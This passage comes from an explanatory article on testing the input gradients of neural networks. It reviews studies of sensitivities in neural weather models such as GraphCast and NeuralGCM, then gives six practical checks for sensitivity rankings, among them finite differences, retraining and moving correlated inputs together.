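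A nearly perfect score on test data does not guarantee correct derivatives everywhere. Higgs and colleagues call Lorenz-63 a best case because its exact equations are known, unlike those of the real atmosphere.

#### Tests on weather models

Researchers can compare the gradients of a large neural weather model with those of a conventional model based on physics. Forecasters have long computed gradients of conventional models, which they call adjoint sensitivities, to find which parts of today's atmosphere a forecast depends on most. The conventional model is also an approximation, so a mismatch does not prove that the network is wrong.

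The results so far are mixed, according to the review by Higgs and colleagues. In a 2025 study of the storm Xynthia, Baño-Medina and colleagues found that the gradients of a neural network and of a physics-based model pointed to the same narrow band of moist air as the main driver of the storm's growth, although the network's pattern was smoother.

Tian and colleagues got a less favourable result in 2026 with two other models. GraphCast, a neural network, had spurious sensitivity at the location of the change, lacked the expected pattern upwind, and overestimated the effect of moisture about tenfold. NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with learned parts, had sensitivities that varied noisily from one altitude to the next. Both models' derivatives were numerically exact, so the errors came from what the models had learned.

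Another 2026 study, by Vonich and Hakim, used GraphCast's gradients to adjust the starting conditions of its forecasts, which reduced errors ten days ahead by 86%. It is hard to say how much of that reduction came from correcting errors in the recorded weather and how much came from compensating for errors in GraphCast itself.

### Checks an analyst can run

Most of these problems have a practical test. The first check below is for mistakes in the calculation, and the others are for conclusions that the calculation doesn't support.

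1. **Compare the gradient with finite differences.** Raise and lower one input by a small amount h and compute [f(x + h) − f(x − h)] / 2h. In a stochastic network, use the same noise for both runs. The result should match the derivative from backpropagation unless the point is very close to a kink. This would catch the PyTorch error described earlier, in which the backward pass stops at z, because finite differences include the effect through z. With very small steps, Bilodeau and colleagues found that rounding could leave the output completely unchanged.

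2. **Repeat with changes of a realistic size.** As in the hand-worked network, a larger change may cross a kink, beyond which the original slope no longer applies. If the order of the inputs changes when the steps are larger, the report should state the size of change to which the ranking applies.

3. **Use several operating points.** Compute the gradient at a few hundred records and count how often each input ranks first. The mean squared derivatives over the same records can identify inputs to drop, if the inputs are close to independent. For a power plant, it also makes sense to look at cold and hot hours separately, since an average could hide an input that matters only in summer.

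4. **Repeat the noise draws.** Compare the zero-noise ranking with the ranking by the gradient of the mean output, estimated from at least a few dozen draws. Compute the sensitivity of the output's spread as well, to catch inputs that affect only the spread.

5. **Retrain the network.** Train five or ten copies from different random starts and compare their rankings. If two inputs swap places between copies that predict equally well, the data do not settle which one matters more.

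6. **Move correlated inputs together.** Estimate from the records how the other inputs usually change when one of them rises, then apply that combined change to the network. A large difference from the single derivative means that the ranking depends on holding the other inputs fixed.

All six checks take little computing time for a model with four weather readings. Retraining a large image model takes far more computing time than any other check, but an analyst who cannot retrain it can still report the ranking as a description of that one trained network.
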